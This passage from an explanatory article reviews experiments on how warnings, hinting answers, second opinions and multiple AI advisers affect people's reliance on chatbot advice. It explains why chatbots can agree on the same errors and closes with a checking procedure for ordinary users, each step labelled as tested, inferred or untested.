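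The researchers see more promise in the results after the AI was turned off. In the third experiment, the warned group was no longer significantly worse than the group that had never had help, while the unwarned group still was. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only a hint that the warning reduced the lasting bias.

Knowing roughly how often the AI erred did not stop people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice more often than any other group, yet they estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. A warning that named the kind of sample the AI got wrong might have worked better, but nobody tested one. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a notice that it often gets recent changes in benefit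 rules wrong.

In the first experiment, the warnings did not noticeably increase errors on other samples. This is weak evidence that warnings are harmless, because people could usually see the right answer for themselves. On an unfamiliar question, a warned user might reject good advice. People may also learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer, according to Bo and colleagues, who tested a reminder to verify.

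### Answers that end with a hint

A chatbot can also encourage people to keep asking questions. Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, borrowed this approach from television cliffhangers. He recruited 300 people in Japan and analysed results from 282. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 to form opinions on public questions, such as whether to charge for ambulances or introduce a carbon tax.

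The plain version only answered questions. The hinting version ended its first answer by naming one kind of person who might support the policy and another who might oppose it, without giving their reasons. A third version added a one-line summary of each person's reasons, and a fourth gave links to the reasons.

People who saw the hints asked more questions than those using the plain chatbot (4.27 per topic instead of 3.56) and spent longer on each topic (680 seconds instead of 567). Their written opinions covered 47% of the perspectives that the researchers had listed, compared with 42%. Each topic had about five listed perspectives, so this amounts to one extra perspective in every four opinions, for nearly two extra minutes per topic.

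Withholding the reasons may not have been necessary. Yamamoto reports that people who got the one-line summaries covered an average of 47.1% of the perspectives in only 532 seconds, though they did not cover significantly more than people with the plain chatbot. People with links asked the most questions, 4.96 per topic, but they did not cover significantly more perspectives than the plain chatbot group either. Clicking on a suggested question evidently takes less thought than coming up with one.

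The experiment did not include planted errors, so it didn't test whether hints help people notice wrong advice. All the extra information came from the same chatbot. Hints are therefore more promising for a decision such as whether to move in with a partner, where the user may have overlooked a consideration, than for finding out when a tax return is due.

### A second adviser

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how a second opinion affects people's use of AI advice. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's verdict on every review. They followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer when the second adviser often disagreed with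 the AI.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, second opinions changed reliance similarly whether the researchers attributed them to a person or to another AI. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them. Disagreement made people doubt the AI but didn't show them which adviser was right.

Some of the second advisers were also poor. Lu and colleagues chose them by how often they agreed with the AI, and those who agreed least did so on an average of only six of the 20 reviews. The AI got five reviews wrong, so even if these advisers were right on all five and on the six where they agreed with the AI, they would have been right on only 11. That is little better than guessing, so the results are weaker evidence about second opinions from competent people.

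In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Overall, people with this option again followed both wrong and right advice less often. Those who requested at least one opinion, and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI, followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. These people had chosen to ask, so they may have differed from the others in ways that the comparison did not remove.

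Consulting more than one AI adviser can help, up to a point. In the main experiment of *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people read short profiles and predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. People did better with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% correct instead of 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% instead of 64%), but not on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

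Unanimous advice was especially persuasive. On the income questions with three advisers, people who started with a right answer kept it 60% of the time when two advisers were wrong, but only 21% when all three were. People also accepted right advice more often when it was unanimous (90%) than when it was split (46%). With five advisers, a single dissenter made people less likely to follow the majority in two of the three tasks. A three-to-two split left them no more accurate than before they saw any advice.

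Giving weight to unanimity was sensible here, because the advisers were more often right when they all agreed. But the advisers were simple statistical programs, with explanations written by GPT-4o, and Tsuchiya and Baba had chosen them to give varied answers. Popular chatbots may give less varied answers.

### Why chatbots can agree on a mistake

Agreement is strong evidence only when advisers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three chatbots are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and all three wrong only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). A unanimous answer would then be wrong about once in 730 cases. The risk is far higher if the chatbots get some of their answers from the same source:

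| Where the answers come from | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent sources for every question | 1 in 730 |
| One shared source for half of the questions | 1 in 17 |
| One shared source for every question | 1 in 10 |

Different chatbots can make the same errors because they learn from much of the same text and can find the same web pages. In the broadcasters' audit, three assistants made the same mistake about the pope. Users can also cause chatbots to make the same error. For example, a tenant in Glasgow who forgets to say they live in Scotland could get answers based on English law from every chatbot they ask.

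A second chatbot will still catch some mistakes. In the Which? test, three other chatbots corrected the false savings allowance that ChatGPT and Copilot had accepted. But a saver who asked only ChatGPT and Copilot might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

### A short procedure for an ordinary user

Nobody has tested the following steps together. A step is "tested" if an experiment changed that behaviour and measured people's decisions, "inferred" if it follows from related findings, and "untested" if it rests on reasoning alone.

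| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the facts, your aim and your firm limits, but leave out your own guess at the answer | Inferred | Users often omit needed facts, and chatbots can repeat users' mistakes |
| If you know something about the subject, write down your own answer before asking | Tested, with no clear gain in accuracy | Kokje and colleagues' final experiment |
| Compare the reply with every limit, including those on points the chatbot asked about | Inferred | Zheng and colleagues' participants missed more faults on those points |
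| Look up the fact that would change your decision if it were wrong, in a source that can settle it | Tested in part | Links to good sources helped people reject wrong answers, but no trial has tested choosing one key fact |
| If you ask a second chatbot, treat disagreement as a reason to look further and agreement as weak support | Inferred | Unanimous advisers persuaded people even when wrong, and chatbots can share errors |
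| Stop when the source has settled the key fact, or when another check would cost more than it is likely to save | Untested | The cost-benefit rule for checking |

The person buying a smart lock would state the one-week deadline, check the recommendation against it, and look up the delivery date on the seller's page. If the lock will arrive in time, they can order it without asking another chatbot. Some questions can't be settled by looking at a page, such as whether a new pain is serious. If a mistake could do great harm, the user should call someone who can examine the problem, such as a doctor, instead of asking more chatbots.
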